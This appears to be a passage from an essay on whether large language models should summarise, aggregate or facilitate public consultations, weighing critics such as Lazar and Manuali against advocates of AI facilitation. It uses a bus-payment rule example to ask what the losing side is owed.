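Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that large language models (LLMs) do not clearly advance democratic values where people have unequal power and disagree deeply about morality. One reason they give is that some steps in democracy are valuable in themselves, not only because they lead to good decisions, so software that performs such a step well can still remove what made it valuable. They also worry that such software could displace the fair, transparent procedures that people need when their interests and values conflict.

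Moral disagreement leaves people without a shared standard for checking the software's answer. Nobody can look up, for example, how many life years a fair kidney allocation rule should give up to help older patients. A patient who loses therefore needs a reason to accept the result based on how the decision was made. Unequal power makes such a reason harder to find, because the same people may lose repeatedly under a system that somebody else chose.

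In the bus consultation, Ruth can still speak if software summarises the comments, but she can't be sure that anybody listens. An official who ignored her letter would be at fault for not reading it. If a summary leaves out her point, though, the official can honestly say they never saw it.

Aggregation can take away a count people can check. A show of hands is crude, but the losers can recount it and know each person had one vote. If a model reads 40 opinions and writes the position it predicts the group will share, Ruth can't tell how much her opinion counted. The residents also lose the chance to bargain, perhaps by keeping cash payment on night buses in return for ending it elsewhere.

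A delegate takes the most away from the people it represents, even if it is perfectly accurate. If it correctly predicts how Ruth would vote, she still hasn't had the chance to abstain in protest, and her neighbours haven't had the chance to persuade her. Better models would reduce the errors in the earlier tests of delegates, but they wouldn't restore either opportunity.

Lazar and Manuali ask what reason a disfavoured minority would have to accept an LLM's verdict. After a fair vote, members of the minority can at least say that their votes counted equally and that they might win next time, but an LLM's verdict gives them neither assurance. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions, but they see a good use for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

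Officials' judgement is opaque too. An official may skim Ruth's letter and forget it without anyone ever knowing. But committees can question officials, and employers can discipline them. When the software makes the same mistake, Ruth is worse off than before unless somebody is responsible for having relied on it.

### Politics without unions or parties

Oleart and Palomo Hernández object to citizens' panels as well as to the AI that might expand them. Zaghouani summarises their objections as depoliticisation and disintermediation. Depoliticisation means treating a conflict between groups as a technical problem, such as how to process more comments. Disintermediation means dealing with citizens individually and bypassing the parties, unions and associations that normally represent them.

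Oleart and Palomo Hernández take their examples from panels the European Commission organised in 2023. At the panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave members headsets for a session in a simulated Commission building. They say that this added nothing to the discussion and created obstacles for older people, and that the panel's final recommendations were very friendly to business. For the panel on studying abroad, the organisers used AI to create portraits of the people the policy was meant to help. Several showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

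Two panels are too few to show that such exercises generally protect business, but the underlying point is strong. A bus drivers' union can hire a lawyer, call a strike and come back next year with the same demand. If 500 drivers each answer an AI interviewer, the regulator may learn more about what they think, but the drivers have no way to act together when it ignores them. Citizens' panels usually break up once they have reported, so they are also easy to ignore later.

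But organisations leave people out too. Ruth's sister has no union, and a charity that speaks for women like her may not have the staff to follow every transport rule. The tools also don't have to replace organised groups. Taiwan followed its Polis votes on Uber with a public meeting of the organised groups. A bus regulator could likewise ask the drivers' union and passenger groups to respond publicly to the panel's findings. That would not fully satisfy Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who want organised groups to have more power, not just a hearing. They also object to relying on large technology companies, which would own much of the software.

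### The case for AI facilitation

In the conference paper *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should help people deliberate on a large scale. They say the current channels fall short because public hearings tend to exclude working parents, shift workers and people who speak the language poorly, and agencies struggle to learn much from thousands of similar letters.

Software could reduce these barriers without making any decisions. A cleaner who can't get to a Tuesday afternoon hearing could read the draft bus rule in Polish and reply after her shift. The software could explain a technical term or help her write down an objection she finds hard to express. Each additional participant requires some computing but little staff time, so the regulator would have less reason to limit the discussion to a small group.

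AI is better compared with existing consultations than with the ideal democracy some critics have in mind. Regulation already favours organised interests, because they can pay people to read long proposals, attend hearings and write detailed replies. The broadband industry could pay for a mass campaign against net neutrality, while most customers probably never knew that a consultation was open. If AI helps even a few more of them make an informed argument, the process could become fairer, though still far from equal. An agency that refuses to use AI summaries may go back to reading a sample of comments rather than reading every one carefully.

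Enríquez and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can help without taking over. In one experiment, a model suggested politer or clearer wording to people with opposing politics. Their conversations improved, but their views on policy did not shift. In a study by Enríquez, people's positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to explain the arguments for their own side, without adding any information. But less extreme views are not necessarily better. A patient who strongly opposes an unfair kidney rule may be right, and critics of depoliticisation would worry about software that calms her down.

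The paper also distinguishes AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, as Polis does, from AI that writes a statement for them, as the Habermas Machine does, and so risks deliberating on their behalf. The case for AI facilitation therefore supports Polis more clearly, and it does not support AI decision-making. Enríquez and colleagues explicitly adopt Lazar and Manuali's advice to keep LLMs at a distance from formal decisions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

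Their argument has weaknesses. They acknowledge that the evidence shows individual parts working in carefully designed settings, not whole systems working reliably in public use. They also present the choice as one between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to keep people's attention. That may be true of social media, but a regulator could instead hold hearings in the evening, pay people to attend or hire more interpreters. And if AI makes it easier to write a good comment, it will do so for lobbyists too.

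### Advice and decisions

Much depends on whether the software advises an official or decides in her place, but not every objection goes away when it only advises:

| Objection | If the tool advises | If the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| A minority has no reason to accept a machine's verdict | Largely answered if an official decides and gives her own reasons | Applies fully |
| Nobody can check how much each view counted | Applies as far as the official relies on the result | Applies fully |
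| People lose the chance to persuade each other | Applies if the tool replaces discussion | Applies unless discussion comes first |
| The process bypasses unions, parties and associations | Applies unless they also get a hearing | Applies, and they have no official to press |
| People who distrust AI stay away | Applies | Applies, probably more strongly |

The word "advisory" can also be misleading. The minister who read that some people were "concerned about passengers who rely on cash" had full authority to reject the summary but no reason to do so, because she couldn't tell from it that an objection was missing. The software therefore determined which objections she considered, even though she made the decision.

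A better test is whether the official could realistically have reached a different conclusion. She would need access to the original comments, enough time to read some of them and permission to disagree. An agency could publish how often its officials depart from the software's recommendations. If they have never done so in 50 decisions, the recommendations may be excellent, but an outsider should examine a few of the cases. This check matters more under a comply-or-explain duty, because an official who disagrees has to do extra work.

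Public consultation also doesn't fit neatly into Lazar and Manuali's division between formal decisions and the informal public sphere. Anyone can comment, as in ordinary public debate, but the law may require the agency to ask for comments and answer them. Using AI to find objections that an official must then answer seems compatible with their view, but turning a model's group statement directly into a rule does not.

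### What the losing side is owed

Participants in Fulay and colleagues' experiment asked for reasons and for ways to revise the proposals. Both requests are reasonable, and the time a regulator saves by using AI should make them easier to meet.

The regulator's reasons have to address the objection that lost. Telling Ruth that 31 of 40 panel members disagreed with her shows that she was outvoted, but doesn't explain why her objection was rejected. The regulator might instead say that a prepaid card bought with cash leaves no record on a joint account, and so protects a woman as well as cash does. Ruth can test that claim. She might reply that the husband's cousin runs the only shop nearby, and the regulator could then add other places to buy a card. The official who made the decision should give the reasons herself, because a language model could defend the opposite rule just as fluently,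 and neither defence would show what she thought.

Ruth is also owed a visible record of her view in words she accepts as accurate. Zaghouani's untested design would let participants ask what their contribution had influenced, and the answer would include how confident the software was. Sometimes the answer would be "nothing", but even that would give Ruth something specific to complain about. To prevent flooding, the design limits each person to three challenges a round, with up to two more for people from underrepresented groups. If the extra allowance depends on a group's share of participants, someone from a group that makes up 8% of participants would get 4.8 challenges and someone from a group that makes up 55% would get 3.9, a difference of only about one challenge.

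An appeal should cover failures in the process, such as a record that merged Ruth's objection with a different one, or an official who never answered it. It should not let people argue the same case again, or no decision would ever be final. Somebody outside the team that ran the consultation should hear the appeal. A court may be able to do this, but most people can't afford to go to one, so a small independent reviewer would be more useful. If Ruth won her appeal, the regulator would have to consider her point and answer it, though it could still keep the rule.

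Zaghouani goes further and wants people to ratify the results, with a right of veto. A veto would protect minorities from a bad change, but also whoever benefits from the existing rule. For example, the bus companies could veto any requirement to keep accepting cash if they had that right.

People who lose a decision also need to be able to reopen it when the facts change or a promise isn't kept. Besides checking that shops still sell the cards, the bus regulator could promise a review if a domestic-violence charity reported that women were getting into danger. People without an organisation behind them should also be able to request a review, perhaps with the support of 50 other passengers.

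People who lose every consultation have little reason to value the chance of winning the next one. A regulator could record which groups lost each consultation and look for patterns across ten or twenty rules that nobody would notice in a single rule. If disabled passengers had lost on fares, stops and payment, the regulator would have a reason to give their next objection more attention, even if the panel had decided each case fairly.

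A later review might change the kidney rule, but it can't help a patient who died while waiting. People who face a loss that can't be reversed need a full answer to their objection before the regulator decides.
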